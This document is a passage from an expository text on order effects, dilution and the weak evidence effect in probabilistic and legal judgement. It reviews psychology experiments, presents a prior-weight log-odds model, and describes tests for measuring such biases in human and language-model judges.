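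In one condition, the sequence was white, white, white, red, white, red, and people gave an estimate after every two beads. Each white bead is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as probable if the box is A. The first pair, both white, therefore has a likelihood ratio of 49/9, or 5.44, which takes a judge from even odds to a probability of 84.5 per cent that the box is A. A white bead and a red bead together have a ratio of 7/3 × 3/7 = 1, so each of the two mixed pairs should leave the judge at 84.5 per cent.

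| Beads so far | Bayes' rule | Mean estimate | Averaging judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, white | 84.5% | 69.3% | 69.2% |
| Then white, red | 84.5% | 64.0% | 63.9% |
| Then white, red | 84.5% | 60.6% | 60.9% |

The last column describes a hypothetical judge who averages the percentage of white beads in each pair, 100 for the white pair and 50 for a mixed one, with an initial impression of 50. Only the weight of that initial impression was fitted to the results, and it equals the weight of 1.6 pairs. Averaging explains why people's estimates started too low and then fell further. But a prior weight on the log-odds explains the fall almost as well. A judge who starts at people's own 69.3 per cent and keeps 0.73 of the log-odds at each mixed pair goes to 64.4 and then 60.7 per cent.

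Recency may also have contributed, because both mixed pairs ended with the red bead, which favours Box B. A hypothetical judge might see the beads one at a time, give each about half its proper weight and carry forward 0.88 of the log-odds at every bead. This judge's estimate would fall from 69 to 64 per cent after white then red, but only to 66 per cent after red then white. This explanation would not apply if the two beads in each pair appeared together. An experimenter can separate the two effects by showing the beads one at a time and reversing the order in half of the mixed pairs.

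### Averaging weak support with strong

Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, proposed that people average without meaning to, by comparing each new item with their current judgement and moving to somewhere between the two. If this is right, even an item that supports their conclusion should lower their confidence when it is weaker than the earlier evidence.

To test this, Lopes asked 39 students to imagine they were machinists. A faulty machine tended to make 75 per cent of its parts either too large or too small, and the students had to judge which from two samples of ten parts. A sample with six large parts and four small ones favours the "too large" hypothesis by 3⁶/3⁴, or 9 to 1, so it should raise confidence in that hypothesis whatever the earlier sample contained.

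Students moved in the right direction 92 per cent of the time when the stronger of two supporting samples came second, but only 25 per cent of the time when the weaker one did. Their ratings of the first sample suggest why. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave 0.91 to a sample with nine large parts and 0.67 to one with six, close to the proportions of large parts. Bayes' rule gives more than 0.99 and 0.90 respectively. A student at 0.91 who read the next sample as 0.67 would naturally lower their rating.

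Lopes found strong recency in the same task. When participants saw a sample with one large part and nine small ones, then a sample with eight large and two small, their final ratings averaged 0.59, favouring "too large". When the order was reversed, the average was 0.28. The correct probability was 0.10 in both orders, because the two samples together contained 11 small parts and 9 large ones. This recency makes it more plausible that the last bead also mattered in Shanteau's task, which was very similar.

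Averaging does not explain everything. Hotaling and colleagues had 19 students sort faces into two families, using faces whose top and bottom halves resembled a family patriarch to different degrees. Students were less accurate when they saw a strongly informative half with a weakly informative one than when they saw the strong half alone, even though both halves pointed to the same family. But they were more accurate with two weak halves than with one, whereas averaging two equal items should produce no gain. Dilution also increased when the experimenters moved the halves apart, so people may combine evidence better when they can take it in as a single whole.

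### Fitting a type

Nisbett and colleagues explained dilution by similarity. People predict low grades for a student who studies three hours a week because that student resembles their picture of someone who fails. Facts about house plants or tennis are not part of that picture, so adding them weakens the resemblance and makes the prediction less extreme.

This explanation implies that irrelevant facts do not always dilute a judgement. In two experiments, Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, varied how typical such facts were of the category. Depending on the facts, they could weaken the prediction, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. An advocate may therefore be able to strengthen a case with irrelevant facts. For example, an advocate who wants a conviction for forgery might mention that the defendant collects fountain pens,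 which is not evidence of guilt but fits the image of a forger.

Similarity cannot explain the bead results. The first two beads are 100 per cent white, while the first four are 75 per cent white, much closer to Box A's 70 per cent. If people had judged by similarity, their confidence in Box A should have risen after the mixed pair. But people do judge by similarity in some tasks of this kind. In another experiment by Lopes, normal machines made equal numbers of large and small parts, while broken ones made 75 per cent too large. Of the 41 students, 23 treated an even split as the best evidence of a normal machine, although seven small parts out of ten would have been stronger evidence.

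A third explanation treats the experiment as a conversation. In ordinary talk, people assume that a speaker mentions things because they matter, so participants look for meaning in whatever the experimenter tells them. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005) tested this with judgements of a product. Irrelevant information diluted the judgements, but not when the experimenters cast doubt on whether the usual rules of conversation applied. However, Tetlock and Boettger found dilution even though they had told their students that the information might not be useful.

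The type of irrelevant fact also seems to matter. In *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward Individual Group Members*, Fein and Hilton (1992) gave people information about a political candidate that was irrelevant to their vote. This weakened the link between people's attitude to the candidate's party and their intention to vote for the candidate, especially when the information was of a kind that is usually informative. This fits the conversational explanation well, since people can more easily imagine a use for such facts. A judge who averages the evidence and values every irrelevant fact at zero would treat all these facts alike.

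The three explanations predict different results in several tests:

| Test | Averaging | Similarity | Conversation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed bead pairs | Confidence falls | Confidence rises, because the sample looks more like Box A | No change, because chance chose the beads | Confidence fell |
| Irrelevant facts typical of the category | Dilution | No dilution, or a stronger judgement | Depends on the meaning people find in them | No dilution, or a stronger judgement |
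| A weaker sample supporting the same side | Confidence falls | Depends on how typical the combined sample looks | Confidence rises, because chance chose the sample | Confidence usually failed to rise |
| A warning that facts may be irrelevant | Dilution continues | Dilution continues | Dilution disappears | Disappeared in one study, continued in another |

No explanation fits every row, so dilution probably has several causes. Averaging predicts best when the evidence is numerical and its source has no motive. For descriptions of people, a designer should also ask what sort of person the irrelevant details bring to mind.

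Irrelevant facts may also not make judgements less accurate. *A dilution effect without dilution* (Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments in which each judgement had an objectively correct answer. As usual, people gave less extreme judgements when irrelevant evidence accompanied the relevant evidence. But those judgements were fairly accurate, and people instead overestimated relevant evidence that appeared alone. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that people noticed a piece of evidence was missing and filled it in with a biased guess. An earlier report, *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, describes the same pattern when people estimated likelihood ratios for simple visual images.

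In Sanborn's task, the irrelevant evidence brought people closer to the truth. Shanteau's participants were already too cautious at 69.3 per cent, and the mixed pairs moved them further from the correct answer of 84.5 per cent. The gap between judgements with and without irrelevant evidence looks the same in both cases, so an auditor can tell whether the evidence helped or harmed accuracy only by using problems with known answers.

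### Is dilution an error?

Dilution is clearly an error in the bead task, but with descriptions of people, the conversational explanation can make it look reasonable. Tetlock and Boettger, citing the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation, note that a good Bayesian would expect an experimenter's facts to be relevant. That expectation alone does not justify a less extreme judgement, because if a judge suspects that a fact matters but has no idea which side it favours, the possible changes in either direction average out to zero.

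Dilution is rational if a helpful and well-informed speaker would have mentioned stronger evidence had there been any. In the forgery example, the judge puts the odds of forgery at 2 after hearing about the date and the paper. Suppose a neutral clerk knows the whole file and picks the most useful remaining fact. A second suspicious fact exists for 60 per cent of forged reports and 20 per cent of genuine ones. The clerk says only that the report has eleven pages. The page count is irrelevant in itself, but the clerk's choice to mention it implies that there is no second suspicious fact. That is half as probable if the report is forged (0.4 against 0.8), so the odds should fall from 2 to 1 and the probability of forgery from 0.67 to 0.50.

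This defence fails when the judge knows that the speaker is partisan. Suppose the remark about the eleven pages comes from a debater who is arguing that the report is genuine and can make only one more statement. A good rebuttal exists for 70 per cent of genuine reports and 30 per cent of forged ones, and the debater would use it if it existed. The debater is therefore 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely to mention the eleven pages instead if the report is forged. The odds of forgery should rise from 2 to 4.67, a probability of 0.82. If the judge instead moves towards 0.50, the debater gains from an irrelevant remark.

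If the debater has unlimited time and adds the page count to a full rebuttal, the page count gives the judge no information and should not change the judge's belief. If time is limited, adding it still should not move that belief in the debater's favour.

People may not adjust for motive in this way. *The dilution effect* (Madsen, Hahn and Vorms, 2017) quotes Kemmelmeier's 2007 argument that dilution also occurs outside the laboratory, including in accounting audits, where auditors have to allow for the possibility that the client is deceiving them. If auditors still dilute their judgements, trust in the speaker cannot be the only cause of dilution.

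### When a feeble argument backfires

In the weak evidence effect, a fact that mildly supports a conclusion makes people believe it less, which is a more extreme problem for an advocate. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes an example from a 2011 paper by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, about whether the Republicans would win the House of Representatives in 2010. The weak evidence in favour was that Colorado's largest newspaper had endorsed a Republican candidate in a close race there.

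Fernbach and colleagues traced the effect to a failure to think of alternatives. Someone considering the endorsement may forget the many stronger reasons why the party might win. This explanation applies even if nobody selected the evidence. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* offers another explanation for cases in which a partisan selected it. If a prosecutor's best witness has only circumstantial evidence, a juror may reasonably conclude that there is no stronger evidence.

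To test this, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins devised a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, but the judge cannot. One wins if the judge decides the average length is above 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Each contestant reveals one stick to the judge and cannot lie about its length. The judge knows what each of them wants.

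We can calculate how much the choice of stick should matter. Suppose each stick is a whole number of inches long and all nine possible lengths are equally likely. Before seeing a stick, the judge should put the probability that the average is above 5 inches at 47 per cent. The table shows what that probability should become after the contestant who wants a high average reveals a stick.

| Length revealed | If the contestant picks at random | If the contestant always shows the longest stick |
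|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 54% | 3% |
| 7 inches | 61% | 20% |
| 8 inches | 68% | 46% |
| 9 inches | 74% | 69% |

A judge sees one of five sticks and must decide whether their average length is high. A 6-inch stick mildly supports a high average if it was picked at random. But if a contestant who always shows the longest stick picked it, the other four are no longer than 6 inches, and a high average becomes very unlikely. Even an 8-inch stick from that contestant barely changes the judge's belief.

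In the experiment, 723 people first put themselves in the contestants' place and said which of five sticks each contestant would show. They then acted as judges, giving ratings from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. After seeing a weak stick, 1 inch from the midpoint, the 485 people who had expected contestants to show their strongest stick moved against the contestant, with an average rating of 34.7. The 238 who had expected a weaker stick averaged 50.1. The evidence therefore backfired only among people who thought they were seeing the contestant's best, and even their ratings moved much less than the table's ideal judge's would.

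A judge who averages the evidence with a neutral starting point could not produce this result, because a weak item can pull such a judge down from a confident belief, as it did with Lopes's students, but cannot move the judge from neutral to the opposite side. A belief-adjustment model with a raised reference point can produce that shift, but it does not explain why the effect should depend on what people expect of the speaker.

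The evidence for the social explanation has some limits. The experimenters did not assign people's expectations at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they tried. The social model that allowed for those expectations fitted the ratings best, but only narrowly. On one measure, where lower is better, it scored −16.4 and the raised-reference-point model scored −13.3, each with a standard error above 9.

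A sophisticated advocate may also avoid the strongest evidence to appear neutral. Barnett and colleagues point out that judges who are unsure of a speaker's motives could then become suspicious of strong evidence. In an adjudication with declared sides, a weak opening is the greater risk, especially if the judge knows the advocate has read the whole file.

### Irrelevant facts in mock trials

Madsen and colleagues tested dilution in a simplified version of a real case from Paris. The defendant, Siem, was accused of an assault that led to another man's death. After reading a summary, 185 people rated how likely Siem was to have committed the assault. They then read that he had repeatedly threatened the victim in a dispute about drugs. Half also read that he walked with long strides and liked to wear bright colours.

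When this information had no named source, the average rating rose by 9.3 points after the threats alone and by 4.8 after the threats and irrelevant facts together. When witnesses provided it, the rating rose by 7.4 points after the threats alone and fell by 1.4 after both. Madsen and colleagues conclude that dilution does not depend on conversation with the experimenter, since it persisted when witnesses were the source.

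The numbers support that conclusion only weakly. In the version without named witnesses, the two groups' final ratings were almost equal (69.9 and 69.2), and the apparent dilution came mostly from a difference in their ratings before they read any of the added facts. In the version with witnesses, a reliable witness always described the threats and an unreliable one always described the clothes, so people may have been reacting to the unreliable witness as well as to the irrelevant fact.

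In another study, 100 people estimated how a jury would respond. When a reliable witness reported the threats, the estimate rose from 57.4 to 71.6, then fell to 63.8 after an unreliable witness described Siem's walk and clothes. When the witnesses' roles were reversed, the unreliable witness's account of the threats lowered the estimate from 64.2 to 56.1. The reliable witness's irrelevant facts then caused no significant change, but there was no strengthened belief for them to dilute. The study shows that people expect juries to respond to irrelevant facts from an unreliable witness, but it does not show whether such facts from a reliable witness would dilute a strong case.

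Dilution also depends on the amount of relevant evidence. In mock criminal cases with plenty of it, flattering, unflattering or neutral but irrelevant facts about a defendant's character changed jurors' attitude to the defendant but did not dilute their judgements of guilt. Dilution appeared only when relevant evidence was scant. Averaging predicts this pattern, because one neutral fact halves the average strength of a case that rests on a single item but reduces it by only a tenth when the case rests on nine equally strong items.

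## Measuring how a judge weighs earlier, later and irrelevant items

A designer can use studies of other judges to decide what to look for, but has to test the judge who will decide the cases, on cases of the same kind. The swap test comes first because it takes little effort and does not depend on any theory of why order matters.

### The swap test

The tester chooses a case with evidence on both sides and obtains a judgement in each of two opposite orders. The items, their wording, the question and the instructions stay the same. The result is a single number, the order shift:

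order shift = final log-odds with the favourable evidence last − final log-odds with it first

A positive shift is a recency effect and a negative shift is a primacy effect. If the judge gives a probability of 0.60 with the favourable evidence last and 0.40 with it first, the log-odds are +0.41 and −0.41, so the shift is about +0.8, a recency effect.

People will remember a case they have already decided, so the tester should randomly assign different people to each order of the evidence. The tester can give every order to the same language model, since it can start each time with no memory of the case.

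If the judge gives only a verdict, the tester has to count how often the verdict changes. This works best with close cases, because even a large shift in the judge's view will not reverse a verdict when the evidence is overwhelming. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed.

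### Telling an order effect from noise

A verdict that changes when the order of the evidence is swapped might also have changed if the judge had heard the same order twice. The tester therefore needs to run each order several times to measure how often the verdict varies within the same order.

Suppose the order of evidence has no effect on a judge, but on a certain kind of case the judge still departs from its usual verdict 13.6 per cent of the time. Two hearings will then disagree 2 × 0.136 × 0.864 = 23.5 per cent of the time. A swap test with one hearing per order would therefore show a changed verdict in nearly a quarter of these cases because of noise alone.

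In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6 per cent of a model's choices went against its own majority choice. However, Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so the figure mixes noise with order effects. A judge that always chose the first answer would score close to 50 per cent even without any noise.

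The experiment still gives a rough idea of how many repetitions a tester needs. On average, it took 11 trials for the majority choice to have a 95 per cent chance of matching the majority across all 50, and 15 for the less stable questions. Setting the models to give their most probable answer every time reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

Suttle and Lillis compared the effect of reversing the arguments with how consistently the models decided the same cases without any arguments. Repeating each order of the arguments is a stricter control, because long arguments may add noise.

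The tester should report the average order shift separately from the rate of changed verdicts, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average but both add to the rate. In one study in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model choosing between two statements favoured the second by an average of 0.036 on the probability scale. In another, the average was only 0.003. Swapping the statements changed the winner about equally often in both studies, in 8.8 and 8.5 per cent of cases. Repeating 493 identical requests changed the winner only 1.4 per cent of the time, so noise explains few of these changes.

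An average order effect near zero might reassure an institution that assigns speaking order by coin toss over thousands of cases, but it is less reassuring to someone whose opponent can work out which order helps in a particular case.

When the judge chooses between two options, the tester can also sort the changed choices by direction. *BayesJudge* (2026) does this for models comparing summaries of texts. Of 908 inconsistent results from Claude Haiku 4.5, 794 favoured the second summary, one favoured the first, and 113 fitted neither pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 inconsistent results, which split much more evenly, with 68 favouring the second summary, 38 favouring the first, and 36 fitting neither pattern. These results measure preferences for a position on the page, and a model may not show the same preferences when it weighs pieces of evidence about a single hypothesis.

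### Moving one item through the series

A judge can pass a swap test and still be sensitive to order. Suppose the judge gives full weight to the first and last of three items but only half weight to the middle one. Reversing the series leaves the middle item where it was, so the final judgement stays the same, but moving that item to the front would change the judgement.

People may plausibly give both early and late items more weight than middle ones. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews experiments in which early items outweighed middle ones and others in which late items did. No experiment had set out to detect both effects, and the usual design, which reverses the order of the items, shows only which effect is larger.

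A tester can detect both by placing one informative item at several positions among neutral ones. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) did this with models judging biology hypotheses in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They put the same experimental result at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 among identical neutral padding, and the direction of the effect differed between models.

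The number to record at each position is the final log-odds minus the final log-odds after the padding alone. It measures how much weight the item still carries when the judge decides. For an item worth +2 in a series of ten, the prior-weight model predicts:

| Position of the item | ω = 0.8 | ω = 1 | ω = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.27 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| Fourth | 0.52 | 2.00 | 3.54 |
| Seventh | 1.02 | 2.00 | 2.66 |
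| Tenth | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the weights are high at both ends and low in the middle, no single value of ω can describe the judge.

### Adding irrelevant true items

To measure dilution, the tester keeps the informative items and their order fixed and adds true statements that have no bearing on the question. The result is the share of the log-odds that survives:

share kept = final log-odds with the irrelevant items ÷ final log-odds without them

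A judge whose probability falls from 0.88 to 0.74 has kept about half of the original log-odds. The case must clearly favour one side, because the ratio of new to original log-odds means little when the original is near zero.

A judge's estimate may change just because the judge is asked for it again. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, describe a 1977 experiment by Troutman and Shanteau with two boxes of beads. One held 70 red, 30 white and 50 blue beads, and the other held 30 red, 70 white and 50 blue. People became less sure which box the experimenters were using after seeing two blue beads, which are equally likely from either box, or one red and one white, which cancel out. They also became less sure after seeing an empty cup.

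The tester therefore needs a control condition in which the judge answers again without receiving anything new. Irrelevant items and cancelling pairs are also worth testing separately. When Labella and Koehler closely followed Troutman and Shanteau's design in 2004, the irrelevant blue beads had no effect, but mixed pairs, which cancel out, made people more confident.

The position of the padding can help identify the cause of dilution. A judge who averages everything at the end shows the same dilution wherever the padding comes. A judge who starts at even odds with a prior weight below 1 shows no dilution if all the padding comes before the evidence, and the most if it all comes afterwards.

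### Asking for interim judgements

The remaining test keeps the items and their order the same, but some judges answer after every item and others only at the end. The difference between their final log-odds shows whether the interim questions moved the judgement. Testing both orders with both ways of answering also shows whether the questions create or enlarge an order shift.

Asking for a judgment after each item could itself create an order effect. Benjamin and colleagues consider the possibility that people collect evidence passively and update only when they have to make a decision. Such a judge would treat all the evidence as one item if asked only once, at the end, and its order would not matter. But the judge would discount the earlier evidence repeatedly if asked after each item.

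The items must also arrive in the same groups in both modes. According to Benjamin's review, Shu and Wu found that people who saw ten signals one at a time reached a different final judgement from people who saw the same ten in twos or fives.

### Deriving recency and dilution from one number

The prior-weight model can connect the results of these tests. In this model, the judge multiplies the old log-odds by ω and adds the new item's weight.

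Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to what one already knew, such as how common a disease is. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 5 per cent of the people tested, and a test that is right 90 per cent of the time. After a positive result, the probability of disease should be 32 per cent, but someone who ignores the 5 per cent entirely will say 90 per cent. After a negative result, that person will say 10 per cent, twice the original figure, even though a negative result should lower the probability.

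Base-rate neglect also produces recency and dilution if the judge treats each judgement as the starting point for the next. Every new item then causes the judge to discount the earlier evidence as well as the original base rate. After three items with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃:

final log-odds = ω³ × starting log-odds + ω² × w₁ + ω × w₂ + w₃

For two items a and b, the effect of swapping them is:

log-odds with b last − log-odds with a last = (1 − ω) × (b − a)

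When b is the more favourable item, the difference is positive if ω is below 1 (recency), negative if ω is above 1 (primacy), and zero if ω is 1.

A judge with ω = 0.8 starts at even odds and hears an item worth +2 in log-odds, then one worth −2. The judge's log-odds rise to 2 and then fall to 0.8 × 2 − 2 = −0.4, a probability of 0.40. In the reverse order, they end at +0.4, a probability of 0.60. A Bayesian would end at 0.50 in either order.

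After three neutral items, the same judge keeps 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the original log-odds, so a belief of 0.88 falls to 0.74. Even a supporting item lowers this judge's belief if its weight is below (1 − ω) × the log-odds already held. At a belief of 0.88, that threshold is 0.4, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

This judge also can never become certain. If each item would double a Bayesian's odds, a judge with ω = 0.8 approaches but never reaches odds of 32 (a probability of 0.97), however many items arrive.

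When ω is above 1, neutral items make the judgement more extreme rather than less extreme. The model therefore does not fit a judge who shows both primacy and dilution.

Misjudging the strength of evidence does not produce an order effect. If ω is 1 and the judge treats every item as half as strong as it is, the final log-odds are the starting log-odds + ½w₁ + ½w₂ + ½w₃, which is the same in any order. The judge is too cautious but passes the swap test. Order also makes no difference if the judge overrates some items and underrates others, provided that each error depends on the item and not on its position.

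### Estimating the prior weight

If the judge gives interim judgements in a swap test, the tester can estimate ω without knowing how strong the items are. The same item meets a different belief in each order and adds the same weight to both, so its weight cancels out:

ω = gap between the two log-odds after the item ÷ gap between them before it

The physicians who estimated the probability of an infection provide a real example. Before they saw the laboratory tests, their average log-odds were 1.27 in one order and 0.71 in the other. Afterward, the averages were 0.04 and −0.24. The gap between the orders shrank from 0.56 to 0.28, so ω is 0.50. The same calculation for the history and examination gives 0.95. A judge with one fixed ω would have the same value for both kinds of evidence. The difference may mean that physicians discounted their earlier beliefs more when they saw laboratory results,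 or that the two kinds of evidence depended on each other.

If the items are presented in only one order, the tester has to know how strong the judge thinks each one is. Assuming that the judge reads them correctly can produce absurd results. Benjamin and colleagues show this with a 1992 experiment by Griffin and Tversky, in which people judged whether a coin favoured heads or tails. When the starting probability of heads was 0.67 and nine of ten spins came up heads, the assumption gives an ω of −1.51, whereas using people's own judgements of the same spins from even odds gives 0.00. A tester can obtain such judgements by presenting each item on its own to a judge who starts at even odds.

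Igoe and colleagues measure errors of strength directly when the right answers are known. They compare how far a model moves its log-odds with how much the odds of being right actually change. A slope of 1 means the movements are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means the model overreacts.

### Evidence for the model

Benjamin combined estimates from experiments in which people updated repeatedly and found an average ω of 0.88, with individual studies ranging from 0.51 to 1.88. At that average, three neutral items would lower a believed probability of 0.88 only to 0.80. People also gave new evidence about half its proper weight, which explains why they can be slow to change their minds and still show recency. Experiments that gave people a base rate and a single sample produced a lower ω, about 0.6, so an estimate from one kind of task may not apply to another.

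*The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* tests the model's account of order most directly, in two online studies with 151 and 116 participants. Each participant watched eight beads come out of a hidden box. Before the first bead and after each one, they estimated whether the box held mostly blue or mostly green beads. They did this 55 times and could lose $5 of their payment for an inaccurate answer.

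The experimenters paired mirror-image sequences of beads. Most of the beads matching the box's main colour came near the beginning of one sequence and near the end of the other. For example, five matching beads and three others from a box with a 60:40 mix should give a probability of 0.69 in any order. A judge with ω = 0.88 who read each bead correctly would end at 0.50 if the five matching beads came first and at 0.74 if they came last.

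Participants were more confident in the right box when the matching beads came late. The difference grew as the sequences became more lopsided, and it nearly disappeared when the matching beads were evenly spread, as the model predicts. All the beads stayed on the screen, so participants did not need to remember them. The second study replicated the recency effect.

*The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* also reports that people with a lower ω showed more recency. The experimenters calculated ω and recency from the same answers, so this support is weaker than it may seem. Another prediction, that people should change their beliefs less when a bead agrees with what they already believe, held in the first study. In the second, it held among people with many unusual beliefs but not among those with few.

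Noise may partly explain this. The experimenters compared people's answers whenever the same opening run of beads appeared at least three times, and people whose answers varied more had a lower ω. If people have only an imprecise sense of their earlier belief, relying on it less may be sensible. A tester who treats noise only as a nuisance could miss this connection.

The evidence that irrelevant items have the same effect is more mixed. Griffin and Tversky's participants started with a 0.90 probability that a coin was biased towards heads. After they saw five heads in ten spins, which favoured neither side, their median answer was 0.60. In a 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people learned that 70 per cent of a group were engineers and the rest lawyers. They gave a median probability of 0.70 that someone was an engineer when they had no description of the person, and 0.50 when they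 had an uninformative one. But Benjamin notes that several later experiments with uninformative descriptions found no such effect.

### Where the model fails

The model has no contrast effect. An item always has the same weight, however confident the judge is, and recency arises only because the old belief fades. The adding form of the belief-adjustment model, which relies on contrast, also predicts recency when opposing items change places, but it predicts no dilution. The swap test and the padding test together can therefore narrow down the cause:

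| How the judge combines evidence | Opposing items swapped | Neutral items added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight below 1 | Recency | Dilution |
| Prior weight above 1 | Primacy | More extreme judgement |
| Prior weight of 1, strength misjudged | No effect | No effect |
| Contrast, with the reference point at 0 | Recency | No effect |
| One average of all items at the end | No effect | Dilution |

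A judge who averages step by step also shows recency and dilution, so these tests cannot distinguish that judge from one with a prior weight below 1.

The model also adds up the items' weights without considering how the items fit together into a story, so it cannot explain why an irrelevant detail that fits a stereotype strengthens a judgement. It does not capture confirmation bias either, in which people interpret ambiguous evidence as support for what they already think. Benjamin and colleagues point out that judges with an ω above 1 would all interpret a new item in the same way, whatever they believed before. If primacy disappears when the tester replaces ambiguous items with clear ones, confirmation bias is the more likely cause.

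Finally, the model sets no limit on memory. A judge with a low ω gives old evidence less weight but can still use it to interpret new evidence. In the forgery case, such a judge would remember that Ana had already said the report was late, and would recognise that Ben might be repeating her. A judge who had forgotten Ana's statement would give Ben's full weight. The tester can tell the two judges apart by adding a late statement that only repeats an early one and seeing whether the judge treats it as new.

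## What to expect from human adjudicators

A designer who has not yet tested a particular judge needs a rough estimate of the order effect to plan for. In recent experiments with criminal cases, people usually rated guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last, often by 10 to 20 points out of 100. Older experiments had more mixed results, and the size of the effect varies greatly from case to case.

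### Professional judges and real cases

The best evidence about professionals comes from a study in Poland, *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025). Its participants were 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people with no legal background. Each participant read summaries of six real cases and rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). Every summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and the researchers varied which came first. In half the cases, participants also gave a rating after the first part.

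Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, who later gave the same cases to two GPT models, report the average final ratings of the human participants:

| When participants gave ratings | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| After each part | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

The order effect averaged 0.21 of the whole scale for lay people, 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for attorneys. Wojciechowski and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups and conclude that there is no evidence professionals are less affected. However, the test fell only just short of significance, and the 80 professionals together averaged about 0.12, little more than half the lay figure. The experiment does show that order still affects people with legal training, but with so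 few prosecutors and attorneys, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit of that training.

The effect varied more between cases than between professions, from 0.29 in a drugs case to zero in a case about a stolen phone. In the drugs case, police found powder on a man, a test kit indicated amphetamine, and he confessed to buying it. A laboratory then found no amphetamine or any other banned drug in the powder. The laboratory result overrides the test kit whichever a judge reads first, so the order should have been easy to ignore.

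In the phone case, the two parts differed mainly over whether one thief or two had taken the phone. Wojciechowski and colleagues suggest that people combine the parts more easily when they are not really opposed. In the adding form of the belief-adjustment model, too, the order effect grows with the strength of the opposing items. But the order effect was only 0.03 in another case, where the two parts plainly conflict. A borrower and her partner said that a moneylender, Jarosław O., had threatened to break her bones, while he denied it and two witnesses failed to support the accusation.

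Participants read the cases at home, so nobody could check that they followed the intended order. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment in a classroom with 52 psychology students, and again found both recency and a stronger effect after an interim rating. Three weeks later, the students judged the same cases with different names, and many of them remembered the cases. The recency effect remained, but the interim rating no longer mattered.

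The researchers also chose cases where they thought order effects were plausible, so their averages may be too high for criminal cases in general.

### The effect of interim judgements

In the Polish experiment, asking for a rating halfway through roughly doubled the recency effect. The second part of the evidence, whether incriminating or exonerating, influenced final ratings more when participants had already rated the first part. Wojciechowski and colleagues call this the Evaluation Bias.

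They explain it with a version of the quantum model in which answering a question moves the arrow of belief onto the line for the chosen answer. In their diagram, incriminating evidence turns the arrow slightly past the line for guilt. Giving a rating moves it back to that line, so the exonerating evidence, which turns the arrow by a fixed angle, leaves it closer to innocence than it would have without the rating. But this prediction depends on where the arrow is just before the rating. If the incriminating evidence had left it short of the line for guilt, the same rating would have weakened the effect of the later evidence.

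Benjamin and colleagues raised the simpler possibility that people discount earlier evidence whenever they have to answer. This cannot be the only cause of recency, because people who gave a single rating also showed some.

Qiao and Lagnado varied the number of judgements more widely. They gave 159 people four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, adapted from the English case of Sally Clark, whose murder convictions the Court of Appeal quashed in 2003. The 81 people who judged the case after every item put the probability of guilt at 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did, and their verdicts also differed with the order. The other 78, who judged it only after each side's complete set, showed no significant order effect, although the reported statistics imply a gap of about 5 points in the direction of recency.

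This conflicts with the Polish results, where judging after each side produced the larger effect. The choice of case may explain this, because two of the six Polish cases showed almost no order effect either. Qiao and Lagnado also asked people how probable the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. Considering both possibilities may have made their judgements less sensitive to order.

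In a follow-up, 93 people judged one side's evidence item by item, then received the other side's evidence all at once. They put guilt at 0.61 with the prosecution last and 0.55 with the defence last, which was not a significant difference. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency depends on people judging the last set of evidence step by step. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +15 points, so a moderate recency effect remains possible. People who judged item by item also received the evidence that way, while the others saw a whole set together, so the difference in recency may come from how the evidence arrived rather than how often people had to answer.

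Qiao and Lagnado used the probability questions to check each person's judgements against that person's own view of the evidence. They divided the person's two answers to get a personal likelihood ratio, then applied it to the person's previous estimate of guilt.

People who answered after every item showed recency, even though their answers came close to these predictions and did not differ significantly from them at any single stage. Small errors could have accumulated, since an error of only about one percentage point per item, spread evenly over eight items and both orders, would produce the whole effect. People may also have judged the same item to be stronger or weaker depending on what came before it, in which case a Bayesian calculation based on those ratings would reproduce the order effect.

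People who judged a whole set at once strayed further from the probabilities their other answers implied. When the defence came last, they put the probability of guilt at 0.50, although their other answers implied 0.63. In the follow-up, the figures were 0.55 and 0.70. An auditor who checked only for consistency at each step would have approved the judges who showed a clear order effect and rejected those who did not.

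Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, found recency even when people gave only one judgement. They studied this partly because German law gives the defendant the last word, while in United States federal courts the prosecution makes the final closing argument. In two experiments with 221 and 332 people, a company accused an employee of stealing money from its safe. Participants could see each item of evidence only once, and then gave a verdict and a probability of guilt. After seeing half the evidence, about half of them also said which verdict they leaned towards.

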